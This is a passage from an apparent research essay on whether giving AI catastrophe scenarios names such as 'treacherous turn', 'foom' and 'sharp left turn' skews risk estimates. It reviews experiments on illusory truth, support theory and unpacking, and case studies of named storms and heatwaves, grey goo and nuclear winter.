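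These findings give no dependable rule that an easy name makes a danger seem smaller or larger. If researchers tested only a few names, such as "foom", "treacherous turn" and "sharp left turn", any effect they found might come from the comic-book sound of one or the hint of betrayal in another, and they would learn little about named scenarios in general.

### Repeating a name and repeating a claim

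The illusory truth effect applies directly to people who repeatedly read the claim "a sharp left turn will happen". To apply it to people who repeatedly see only the name, the critics have to assume either that familiarity with a subject makes new statements about it seem truer, or that readers turn the name into a claim themselves.

McLennan tested the first assumption with trivia. In the thesis's example, someone reads that the Nile flows northward and later judges whether the Nile is the longest river in Asia. If fluency alone produces the feeling of truth, the familiar words "the Nile" should make the false claim seem more true. The referential theory predicts no such effect, because reading about the river's direction doesn't connect it with Asia.

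In the first experiment, 292 people rated how interesting 40 claims were, spent ten minutes on picture puzzles, and then classified 40 claims as true or false. Ten of the second set were exact repetitions, ten were new, and twenty combined a familiar part with a new one. People called repeated claims true more often than new ones, by 25 percentage points. They called claims with only a familiar subject true about 4 points less often than new ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

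People may still have remembered the original claims and noticed that the partly familiar ones were different. In the second experiment, 208 people therefore took the test about three days later, when they would have forgotten more. Claims repeated in full still had a 15-point advantage, and a familiar subject again did not help. A third experiment, also with 208 people, showed the partly familiar claims alongside either repeated claims or new ones, in case people notice fluency only by contrast. The partly familiar claims stayed within about one point of the new ones in both groups. The margins of error allow a gain of up to 7 points, so there could still be a small effect.

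The 25 points don't show that anyone's credence rose by 25 points. McLennan had left out claims that nearly everyone considers true or nearly everyone considers false. People were probably close to undecided on many of the rest, and a slight push is enough to change an undecided person's answer from "false" to "true".

These experiments are the most direct evidence here on whether a familiar name lends credibility to a new claim, and they count against the critics. They suggest that a student who has often read that Soares wrote about the sharp left turn would not become more inclined to believe that one will happen. However, McLennan's participants read full claims about each subject rather than bare names, and they read them only once. They also had no reason to doubt that the Nile exists, whereas the main question about a sharp left turn is whether one will ever happen.

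In a well-known 1989 experiment, the psychologist Larry Jacoby and colleagues used names alone. People read a list of names that belonged to nobody famous, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. A day later, they mistook these names for famous ones more often than they did similar names they hadn't read. They did not make this mistake immediately after reading the list, when they could still remember where they had seen the names.

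Fame is close to what step 3 describes, since famous things are those that other people already know about. A newcomer who half remembers the term "treacherous turn" might similarly assume that it is a standard concept, which could lead to the effects of label entrenchment. But someone can think a name is well known without thinking the event it describes is likely.

The second assumption, that readers supply the missing claim, is harder to test. Some readers may complete "the sharp left turn" as "the sharp left turn that is coming", while a skeptic may complete it as "the sharp left turn that Soares wrongly predicts". If these silent completions affect belief as printed statements do, the same name would strengthen opposite beliefs in these two readers. Ye and colleagues also describe an argument that repetition increases perceived truth only when the repeated statements agree in meaning.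 If so, ten posts that use the name while disputing whether the event will happen would not count as ten repetitions of one claim.

Writers can also repeat a claim without stating it, by using phrases such as "after the treacherous turn" that presuppose it. Repetition does not have to be word for word to have an effect. In the 16 results where experimenters repeated a statement's meaning in different words, the average effect was 0.63, compared with 0.36 for exact repetition, though Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two. Repeatedly presupposing a treacherous turn might therefore have the same effect as repeatedly stating that one will happen, but these experiments did not test presuppositions. If it does have the same effect, counting the sentences on a forum that assert or assume that the turn will happen would be a better measure of the risk of unearned belief than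 counting every mention of "the treacherous turn".

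## Experiments on singling out and imagining a possibility

McLennan's participants judged one trivia claim at a time, but someone who estimates the risks of AI has to divide 100% among many possible futures, most of which she has never thought about. Those she doesn't consider separately go into the *catch-all*, the category "anything else". When she learns the name "treacherous turn", she takes one possibility out of the catch-all and gives it its own estimate. Singling out a possibility in this way can change people's estimates a great deal, even if they learn nothing new about it.

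### Causes missing from a list

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They asked college students to think of 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to estimate how many of the delays were due to each of several causes. The students worked from a diagram called a fault tree. The full version listed six causes (the battery, the fuel system, other engine problems, the starting system, the ignition system and mischief) and ended with "All Other Problems". Two other groups saw versions with three of the six causes missing.

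Students with the full diagram blamed the starting system, the ignition system and mischief for 39% of the failures, and all other problems for 7.8%. Students whose diagram left out those three causes should therefore have attributed about 47% to other problems, but on average they attributed only 14%. Most of the missing share went to the causes still shown, including the battery, whose share rose from 26% to 43%.

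The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average.

| Who saw a shortened diagram | Causes missing from it | Share put under "other" | Share that would match the full diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

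The mechanics moved about two fifths of the missing share into the catch-all, while students with the same diagram moved about a sixth. Expertise may have helped a little, but only 16 mechanics saw the shortened diagram and 13 saw the full one.

People gave a cause about the same share whether they saw it merely mentioned or broken down in detail. But splitting one cause into two raised its total share by about 30%. If this holds for AI, naming a danger on a list might affect estimates as much as a page of description, and listing one danger as two might affect them more.

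Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found similar neglect of the catch-all among 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although these cover the same possibilities. All the doctors had surely heard of appendicitis, so the long list did not raise the estimate by telling them about an illness they didn't know.

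The longer list also lowered the average estimate for gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%. Naming a new possibility may therefore lower the estimates for others already named. A reader who learns about the sharp left turn could lower her estimate of a treacherous turn and leave her total for AI catastrophes unchanged. But the total can also change. In a second fault-tree study, people who saw a shortened diagram gave a lower overall probability that the car would fail.

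These comparisons show that people given different lists disagree, but they don't show who is right, because Slovic and colleagues checked students' estimates only against other students' estimates and not against repair records. A student could also reasonably assume that whoever drew the diagram had included the main causes, in which case a short list is some evidence that the catch-all category is small.

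### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They suggested that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. If A and B are descriptions of two alternatives, then

judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) is the *support* for A, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that a person has in mind. *Unpacking* a description means replacing it with a list of its parts, for example replacing "homicide" with "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger". According to the theory, unpacking tends to raise total support and never lowers it. The list may remind people of parts they had forgotten, and it draws attention to the parts they remembered.

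Suppose someone judges the support for "AI catastrophe" to be 3 and the support for its absence to be 97, so she puts the probability at 3 / (3 + 97), or 3%. A writer then divides "AI catastrophe" into three named routes that cover exactly the same outcomes. She judges their support to be 2, 1.5 and 1.5, for a total of 5, so her estimate rises to 5 / (5 + 97), or about 4.9%. Her odds have risen by two thirds without any new evidence. Under Bayes' rule, they should rise that much if she learned something 1.67 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one.

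The formula also implies that asking about a danger does not by itself make it seem more likely. When there are only two possibilities, and nobody unpacks either, their judged probabilities should add up to 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues tested this by having 149 medical students read about a man in the hospital with a heart attack. Half estimated his chance of surviving the stay, and the other half estimated his chance of dying. The average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. Similarly, asking about "AI catastrophe or no AI catastrophe" may not make a catastrophe seem more likely.

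The distortion appears when people are asked about one possibility and its several alternatives are not listed. Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same case to 52 experienced physicians but asked each about only one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in the hospital, 26% for dying later within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, so the estimates should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. Singling out an outcome also pushed each group's average estimate above the frequency in published research, a real standard that the fault-tree experiment lacked.

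The physicians may have taken the question as a hint that the outcome was plausible. Redelmeier and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect, because the physicians knew that others were judging different outcomes. They also mention experiments outside medicine in which the effect appeared even though participants knew that the researchers had picked the possibility at random. Those experiments are close to the test in which an experimenter draws a name from a hat, except that the researchers singled out a possibility by describing it rather than giving it a new name.

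A longer list can also change people's decisions. Medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache who had been taking steroids for lupus for years. When the text mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious causes, such as an infection inside the skull, 32% did.

### When listing examples lowers an estimate

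Later experiments found that unpacking can reduce a probability estimate, which support theory rules out. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) compared broad descriptions with versions that listed a few examples and then added "or some other" member of the category. Typical examples had no effect on people's estimates, but atypical ones lowered them.

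An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers shows how large the drop can be. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 British and American students questions such as how likely it is that Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hates some types of pets. Across all the questions, the average answer was 56.2% when the question gave no examples, 57.3% when it mentioned a typical example (tarantulas, in Sarah's case) and 44.6% when it mentioned an untypical one (horses). "Horses or some other types of pets" covers exactly the same animals as "some types of pets", so the drop of almost 12 points is illogical.

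Students who had only memorized the atypical examples before answering the plain question gave an average of 55.0%, about the same as students who had never seen the examples. An example therefore had to be part of the question to affect the answer. If names work like these examples, people who know the word "foom" may give the same estimate of AI catastrophe as anyone else, until a question or an article prompts them to judge foom in particular.

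Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, explain the drop by suggesting that listed examples replace the ones people would have thought of on their own. A person who hears "death from a disease" probably thinks of heart disease or cancer. Someone who hears "death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" thinks mainly about those three and gives a lower estimate. On this account, an atypical example can also raise an estimate if people find it more likely than what it replaces.

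"Catastrophe caused by foom or in some other way" could therefore seem less likely than "catastrophe caused by AI". A listener who finds foom ridiculous might think about it instead of the terrorist with a chatbot she would otherwise have imagined. A far-fetched example can make the whole category seem far-fetched, which is a better objection to cute names for disasters than the way they sound.

In four experiments with 1,115 people, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai found that people gave higher probability estimates when the listed examples were varied than when they were similar. For instance, participants thought an Italian businessman was more likely to visit "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city" than "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city". The treacherous turn, foom and the sharp left turn are fairly similar examples, since all three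 are about an AI that outgrows human control. A list that also included a war fought with AI weapons might raise the estimate for AI catastrophe more.

In six studies reported in *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found that unpacking an event into its details often made it seem less likely, especially when people could already call those details to mind easily. The extra words made the event harder to think about, and participants took this difficulty as a sign that it was unlikely.

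These results limit what the critics can claim. Unpacking seems most likely to raise an estimate when it reminds people of something they had overlooked. In an experiment that Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski discuss, people thought a trial was more likely to end in "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to end without a guilty verdict, probably because many had forgotten about hung juries. A newcomer to AI risk may likewise have overlooked the possibility of a treacherous turn until she hears the term. A specialist already knows about it, so the term could leave her estimate unchanged or even lower it.

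### Imagining a catastrophe

Names also make it easier to ask people to picture an event. Before the result of the 1976 American presidential election was known, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Carroll (1978) reports in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* that those who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Kitzmann and Mistele point out in *The Availability Heuristic* that the participants fully understood that the scene was hypothetical. Calling an event "hypothetical" may therefore do less than careful writers hope to keep readers from thinking it more likely.

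Earlier researchers had asked people to explain why an imaginary event happened, and thought that explaining the event made it seem more likely by supplying causes. Carroll asked some of his students to explain the event as well as imagine it, and they gave the same predictions as students who had only imagined it. He concluded that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture it.

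The effect had limits even in Carroll's own research. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined their college football team having a good or a bad season. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major postseason game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. It is unclear which prediction is more like an estimate of AI risk, though a date or a percentage more closely resembles the numerical record.

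Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a reprint of a 1985 article) describes an experiment in which students imagined having an invented disease. Some imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others imagined symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the familiar symptoms made the disease seem more likely, while struggling to imagine the others made it seem less likely. The disease had the same name in both versions, so the name can't account for the difference.

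The treacherous turn is fairly easy to imagine because people know stories about traitors. The sharp left turn is harder to imagine because it concerns abstractions like abilities and alignment, which makes it more like an inflamed liver than a headache. If Sherman and colleagues are right, asking people to visualize a sharp left turn could make them more skeptical of it.

In 1991, Derek Koehler reviewed the research on imagining and explaining events. He argued that a person who imagines or explains an event temporarily treats it as true and is then slow to give up this point of view. She notices evidence that fits the event and interprets doubtful evidence in its favor. He also discussed a remedy, which is to imagine or explain a different outcome too. Forecasters who write a story about an AI takeover could follow it with an equally careful story in which the same AI system never causes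 one.

How easily people can imagine examples also affects their judgments about unlikely events. In the two experiments in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors considered a defendant's claim that his DNA matched the crime sample only by coincidence. They took the claim more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

None of these experiments compared an event that had a name with one that didn't, but figures from Slovic and colleagues suggest that a name is not enough to make people overestimate a danger. Students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. They estimated 564 deaths from tornadoes, when the actual figure was about 99, and 1,476 from diabetes, when the actual figure was about 39,000. Everyone knows the word "diabetes", but the disease kills people one at a time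 and rarely makes the news. Part of this pattern reflects a general tendency to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, but the most overestimated causes also tended to be dramatic.

### Stories that seem likelier than the events that contain them

A detailed story is often easier to imagine than a general category, although each added detail is another way for it to be wrong. In 1982, psychologists asked some professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others to estimate the chance, over the same period, that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

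These answers can't all be right, because every future with both events is also a future with a suspension. Judging the longer description likelier is a mistake psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*. The invasion gives the suspension a cause, so the two together make more sense as a story than a suspension with no stated reason.

People make a corresponding mistake with "or". Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that participants very often judged "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone, even though they had not misread it as "A or B, but not both". Their answers fitted averaging, in which adding an unlikely alternative to a likely one lowers the estimate instead of raising it. Averaging would also explain why "horses or some other types of pets" got such low estimates.

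A named scenario is usually a specific story. A reader might well think Bostrom's story of the treacherous turn is more likely than "AI kills many people", although the general claim includes that story and every other way AI could kill many people. Something similar may have happened in a survey of AI researchers, where the median answer was higher for a narrower question about catastrophe than for a broader one.

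### Correction or inflation

The forecasters' estimates were inconsistent, but this does not show which group was wrong. The story of the invasion may have misled people into saying 0.47%, or 0.14% may have been too low because the other forecasters had not thought of Poland. Critics of named scenarios tend to assume the first kind of error. But if people underrate whatever a list leaves out, naming a catastrophe may correct a mistake they were already making.

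Engineers have made that mistake with serious consequences. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core, but their control cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer thinks each system has a 10% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, all five will fail together once in 100,000 emergencies. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fire disables everything, the true figure is about 100 times higher. Engineers call the failure of several systems from a single cause a common-mode failure. If learning that term helps the engineer remember the cables and multiply her estimate by 100, it has helped her reason correctly.

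Floods are a similar case outside engineering. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains treated the worst flood they remembered as an upper limit. Kates blamed their inability "to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe of the kind that Bostrom or Soares describes, so most people might underestimate one for the same reason. If so, it would be reasonable for their estimates to rise somewhat after the catastrophe is named, but this doesn't establish how much they should rise.

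Whether raising an estimate corrects it depends first on what the estimate already included. A reader might put AI catastrophe at 3% without ever considering a treacherous turn. When she learns about it, she should raise her estimate if she finds the reasoning plausible, because the 3% left out that route to catastrophe. Another reader might have already considered a treacherous turn when she arrived at 3%, so the name is only modest evidence for her. If she goes to 5% because the danger is now listed separately, she is behaving like the person in the invented example of support theory.

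Even a reader who had overlooked the route can raise her estimate too far. The physicians who judged a single outcome gave estimates above the published frequencies, so taking a possibility out of the catch-all can turn an underestimate into an overestimate. Her new estimate should depend on the reasons for expecting a treacherous turn, such as whether training is likely to produce hostile aims and whether examiners would miss them. If she can't give such reasons, she has made the same mistake as Yudkowsky's detectives, who began to suspect Mortimer without evidence.

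Overlap between named scenarios also inflates the total estimate. The same AI could go through foom and then make a treacherous turn. Suppose a forecaster gives each a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, and half of the catastrophes involving each one also involve the other. The chance of at least one is then 4.5%, whereas adding the two would give 6%. The causes on a fault tree are supposed to be mutually exclusive, but the people who named these scenarios never intended them to be.

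Naming only the dangerous outcomes causes the most serious problem. In the support theory example, dividing catastrophe into three routes raised its total support from 3 to 5, while the safe future remained undivided, with a support of 97. Suppose someone also divided the safe future into parts: abilities might improve too slowly to surprise anyone, training might not produce hostile aims, or examiners might find such aims in time. If this raised its support by the same proportion, to about 162, the estimated probability of catastrophe would be 5 / (5 + 162), or 3% again. *Support Theory* reports that, in experiments, unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability of an event.

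Writers on AI have a few names for good outcomes, such as "alignment by default", which means that ordinary training turns out to give AI systems acceptable goals. Dangers have more names because people want to prevent them. Similarly, a fire inspector has terms for many ways a building can burn but none for the ways it can stay standing. He can safely use his list to check the wiring, but it would mislead him if he used its length to estimate the chance of a fire.

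Slovic and colleagues describe how such a list can backfire. An engineer who wants to reassure an audience about burying nuclear waste might explain why every way radioactive material could escape is improbable, but the audience may go home thinking about how many things could go wrong. Something similar seems to have happened to the biologists who drew public attention to remote risks of recombinant DNA research in the 1970s. According to one account that Slovic and colleagues quote, much of the later discussion "completely lost sight of the fact that the dangers were hypothetical". Critics say almost exactly the same about AI. But nobody measured how much of the alarm over recombinant DNA came from naming the risks and how much from the dispute that followed.

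Giving both sides the same number of names would not guarantee a fair estimate, however. People on a flood plain can picture a dry year without a name for it, but they neglect the possibility of a flood. If most people likewise find it easy to picture a future in which AI causes no disaster, naming only the dangers could make their estimates more accurate. If they already picture disasters more easily, from seeing so many films about them, the same names would make their estimates worse. Both kinds of people probably exist, so a new name could improve some readers' estimates and worsen others'.

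Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, instead of setting one specific diagnosis against everything else. Someone estimating the chance of a treacherous turn could do the same by listing specific ways an AI might remain harmless, as well as specific ways it might not. The advice is harder to follow for AI than for medicine. A doctor can look up the main causes of abdominal pain, but no one has a complete list of the ways advanced AI could turn out, and much of the probability may belong to outcomes nobody has described.

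## Named storms and named catastrophes outside AI

Weather forecasters regularly name events that have not happened yet. The British and Irish weather services may name a storm two days before it reaches land, and by the end of the week people know whether the forecast was right. Researchers have compared warnings that name a storm or heatwave with warnings that don't, and have studied what people did during real storms and heatwaves. These studies are probably the closest anyone has come to testing the critics' claim on real hazards. They are an imperfect test because nobody doubts that storms exist, whereas "the treacherous turn" refers to a kind of event that may never occur.

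### Warnings with and without a name

The Weather Channel, a private American broadcaster, began naming winter storms in 2012, and some meteorologists dismissed the names as a marketing gimmick. In UConn Today's *The Impact of Winter Storm Names* (2017), the communication researcher Adam Rainear recalls people online joking about the cartoon fish during Winter Storm Nemo. He wondered whether a silly name makes a warning less believable. Critics of the term "foom" complain that it has this effect.

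In *What's in a #Name?* (2016), Rainear, Lachlan and Lin showed 407 students in the northeastern United States a made-up Weather Channel tweet forecasting up to a foot of snow in parts of New England that weekend. Some students read about Winter Storm Bill, some about Winter Storm Zelus, and the rest about "the Winter Storm".

Students rated the severity of winter storms at 4.73 on a seven-point scale after reading about a storm named Bill, 4.70 after reading about one named Zelus and 4.66 after reading about one with no name. They rated their own vulnerability to such storms at 4.94, 4.77 and 4.85, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the names did not significantly affect how much students trusted the channel. These figures are preliminary, but *What's in a #Name?* (2017), the published version, also reports little difference.

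With about 135 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a rise in perceived severity of up to about 0.3 points. The questions were also about winter storms in general, and students from a snowy region probably had settled opinions about them. The unnamed version still referred to "the Winter Storm", so it presupposed a storm just as much as the others did.

Names seem to matter slightly more when they are frightening. For years, the Italian media have named the areas of high pressure that cause heatwaves after figures from myth and ancient history, such as Cerberus and Nero. In *How concerning is Lucifer?*, Summers, Taylor and colleagues (2024) asked 2,152 people in England and 1,981 in Italy to imagine a heatwave warning the following summer. The heatwave had a threatening name (Lucifer, or Lucifero in Italian), an ordinary one (Arnold) or no name. Participants rated how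 concerned they would be on a scale from 0 to 100.

In England, the name Lucifer raised concern by about 5 points and Arnold by about 3 among people who remembered how warm the previous June had been. The names accounted for less than 1% of the variation in concern, but this understates the effect. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants, Lucifer added about 6 points, roughly the gap between people one step apart on a five-point scale of concern about climate change. Neither name changed how likely people said they were to protect themselves from the heat.

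Italians were no more concerned about a heatwave named Lucifero than about an unnamed one, but the group whose heatwave was named Arnold was about 2 points less concerned than the other two groups. Summers and colleagues suggest that people who are used to imposing names may take a mild name as a sign of a mild heatwave. If so, a name's effect depends on the other names people know. A "sharp left turn" might sound like a minor problem to someone who has already heard of "doom".

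Sprengholz, Bruckmann and Wolstein (2025), in *Effects of naming heatwaves on risk perception and protective behaviour*, found, contrary to their prediction, that a name made older Germans less worried about a heatwave. They asked 272 people aged 60 to 86 to imagine reading a newspaper article about a coming heatwave. Those who read about a heatwave called "Anton" or "Antonio" rated the risk to their health about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than those who read about a nameless one, and were less inclined to cool their homes in advance.

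One explanation the researchers offer is that people think experts are monitoring a named heatwave more closely. Similarly, a newcomer to AI risk could find the term "treacherous turn" reassuring if she assumes that specialists who have a name for the problem have it under control. The researchers also suggest that participants may have found naming a heatwave exaggerated.

But in this experiment the name partly replaced the description instead of adding to it. In English translation, the unnamed article uses the word "heatwave" four times. The named ones use it once and then refer only to Anton or Antonio, ordinary first names that don't suggest a health hazard. Part of the drop in perceived risk may come from using the word "heatwave" less often.

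| Experiment | Participants | Names | Compared with no name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainear and colleagues | 407 American students | Bill, Zelus | Severity 0.07 and 0.04 points higher out of 7; neither significant |
| Summers and colleagues, England | 2,152 adults | Lucifer, Arnold | Concern about 5 and 3 points higher out of 100 |
| Summers and colleagues, Italy | 1,981 adults | Lucifero, Arnold | Concern not significantly different for Lucifero; slightly lower for Arnold |
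| Sprengholz and colleagues | 272 older Germans | Anton, Antonio | Health risk about 0.5 points lower out of 7 |

Summers and colleagues also mention a 2018 experiment in which participants rated an unnamed tropical storm as slightly more severe than named ones. So names have slightly raised the perceived danger in some experiments and slightly lowered it in others. In these experiments, researchers never asked participants how likely the event was to happen. Participants already knew that a storm or heatwave was on its way, so the researchers could not observe whether a name helps the news reach people.

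### Storm Doris and heatwave Zoe

The British and Irish weather services began naming storms in 2015, partly because media outlets were using different names for the same storm. They named Storm Doris on February 21, 2017, two days before it crossed both countries. *Storm naming and forecast communication* (Charlton-Perez, Vukadinovic Greetham and Hemingway, 2019) tracked the use of the name in newspapers and in a sample of 29,019 British tweets about extreme weather and its effects.

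More than 40% of tweets about extreme weather mentioned Doris on the day of the storm and the day after. Newspapers used the name in reports on two parliamentary elections held on the day of the storm, and a football manager mentioned it when explaining his team's training schedule. But hardly anyone tweeted about Doris on the day it was named. The count rose from 385 tweets the day before the storm arrived to 3,899 on the day itself, so most people seem to have been reacting to the weather rather than to the name.

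Charlton-Perez and colleagues also looked for a change in behavior by comparing motorway traffic in central England during Storm Doris with traffic during an unnamed storm that hit a similar area in February 2014. On the day of Doris, traffic began to fall during the morning rush hour and was far below normal by 10 a.m. In 2014, it fell only after the rush hour and was almost back to normal by 3 p.m. It dropped again that evening, partly because overturned vehicles had closed some sections of road.

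The researchers tentatively suggest that drivers may have stayed home earlier because the name had made them more aware of the warnings. However, the strongest gusts also came earlier in the day during Doris. Comparing two storms three years apart can't separate the effect of the name from the timing of the wind, or from changes in how people got their weather news. The warnings do favor the name as an explanation, because the 2014 storm had both amber and red warnings, red being the most serious level, so drivers then had at least as much official reason to stay off the roads.

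A few weeks before Doris, some newspapers gave its name to the wrong storm. On February 1, the Daily Mail ran the headline "The Wrath of Doris: 80mph Winds Set To Batter UK". Doris was the next name on the list, but forecasters had said only that the storm "would be" the first named storm of the year, and it never qualified for a name. The newspaper dropped the forecasters' conditional and used the name as if the matter were settled, which is very close to what critics say happens with AI scenarios. Still, the forecasters had issued warnings about high winds, and only a small number of tweets followed.

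In July 2022, Seville became the first city to name a heatwave, calling five days of extreme heat Zoe. The name was part of a warning system that also categorized heatwaves by the number of extra deaths they were likely to cause. That autumn, researchers surveyed 2,022 adults in southern Spain and Madrid (Metzger, Baharav and colleagues, 2024, *Beliefs and behaviors associated with the first named heat wave in Seville*). Only 6% could recall the name unaided, and another 26% said they remembered it when the researchers mentioned it.

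People who recalled the name Zoe without prompting reported taking slightly more precautions during the last heatwave they remembered. For example, they reported about 0.27 more of the five listed ways to avoid the heat and about 0.26 more of the three listed ways to help or warn others. Metzger and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, income and health, but people who pay attention to heat warnings are more likely both to remember a name and to take precautions. The researchers had planned to compare Seville and Córdoba with regions outside the campaign, but they dropped the comparison because people in those regions had heard of Zoe almost as often, probably from the news.

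The survey therefore can't separate the effect of the name from that of the campaign, or either effect from existing differences between people who notice such things and people who don't. There was no similar campaign without a name to compare it with. Officials also announced the name two days after the heat began, so it could hardly have prompted anyone to prepare in advance.

Remembering the name was quite different from remembering what it meant. Only 15% of participants picked the right category system from six options, slightly fewer than expected from guessing. Among people who recognized the name after a prompt, 52% agreed that named weather events are more dangerous than unnamed ones, compared with 40% of those who didn't recognize it. But remembering Zoe had no reported link with general beliefs about the dangers of heat. At most, people seem to have learned that named events are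 dangerous, without learning how dangerous they are.

In Seville that lesson was correct. The system reserved names for heatwaves in its highest category, those forecast to raise deaths by at least 30%. British forecasters likewise name only storms that could cause serious damage or disruption, and the Weather Channel requires a storm to affect at least 2 million people. Someone who knows these rules has reason to worry more about a storm once it has a name. Writers on AI have no such threshold, so they can name a scenario as soon as they think of it.

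### Grey goo

People have also named catastrophes outside AI that, like the treacherous turn, had never happened at the time. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made nanotechnology famous, the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could build copies of themselves from whatever they found in nature. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes his warning that artificial "plants" no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real ones and fill the biosphere with inedible leaves. Such an event is usually called "grey goo", though the same book considers "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the environment, more accurate.

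Few people outside the field have heard of global ecophagy, but grey goo became a popular subject for science fiction. University of Toronto Magazine connects it with Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, in which swarms of tiny robots attack people. The following year, remarks by the Prince of Wales led to what Physics World called banner headlines about robots turning the planet into grey goo. According to Physics Today, grey goo got more attention in the popular press than any other worry about nanotechnology, although scientists widely dismissed it.

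The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many participants in a workshop thought self-replicating nanorobots, the basis of the "grey goo" scenario, were probably physically impossible. Grist's *U.K. Nanotech Study Panel Urges Caution* reports that a member of the British panel that published its nanotechnology study in 2004 called the scenario "science fiction". As with foom, many specialists who knew the name did not expect the event.

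Drexler later played down the scenario, for a different reason. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that factories could build things molecule by molecule without self-replicating machines, and that this would be simpler and more efficient. Nobody would therefore have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator needs. Their argument gave a reason to think the accident unlikely, but it didn't rule it out. Even the press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), quotes Drexler as saying that runaway replicators are "theoretically possible".

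In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wrote that if he could go back 20 years, he would still warn people about the risks, but he regretted the catchy alliteration. A scenario called "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", he wrote, "would have had a lower profile". This is unusually good testimony, because few people who warn of a catastrophe later say they regret its name. But it is about how much attention the scenario received, and he did not say that a duller name would have made people think the event less likely.

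Drexler also blamed the imagery. He wished he had described nanotechnology sooner as a bulky desktop machine with a fan and small rubber feet, which would not have suggested a swarm. He thought the publicity had led people into error in both directions, frightening some of the public and prompting researchers who wanted to protect their own fields from the association to make "false scientific denials" of his original ideas. If he is right, a famous name can make some people underestimate a scenario's probability, because people are tempted to call a scenario impossible when it embarrasses their profession.

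The public may have been less frightened than the headlines suggested. In 2004, 18 years after Drexler's book, respondents to an American survey chose which of five nanotechnology risks was most important to avoid, according to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded. Only 12% chose the uncontrollable spread of self-replicating nanobots, known as grey goo, the lowest share for any of the five, while 32% chose the loss of privacy. The question was about importance rather than likelihood, so someone who thought grey goo fairly likely could still have chosen privacy.

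### Nuclear winter

The scientists who introduced "nuclear winter" published the name along with calculations that others could check. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues estimated that smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war could block so much sunlight that temperatures on land would fall to between −15 and −25 °C. Turco coined the name, and Sagan, already famous from television, presented the idea in a Sunday newspaper magazine nearly two months before the paper came out in *Science*. As with Vulcan, the name's influence cannot be separated from that of the man who promoted it.

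In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider challenged the estimate, using a model that better accounted for winds and the warmth of the oceans. They found much milder cooling, which people nicknamed "nuclear autumn". When Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, Sagan warned that the smoke might damage harvests across much of Asia. The smoke stayed too low in the atmosphere to do so, and he later listed the warning among his mistakes.

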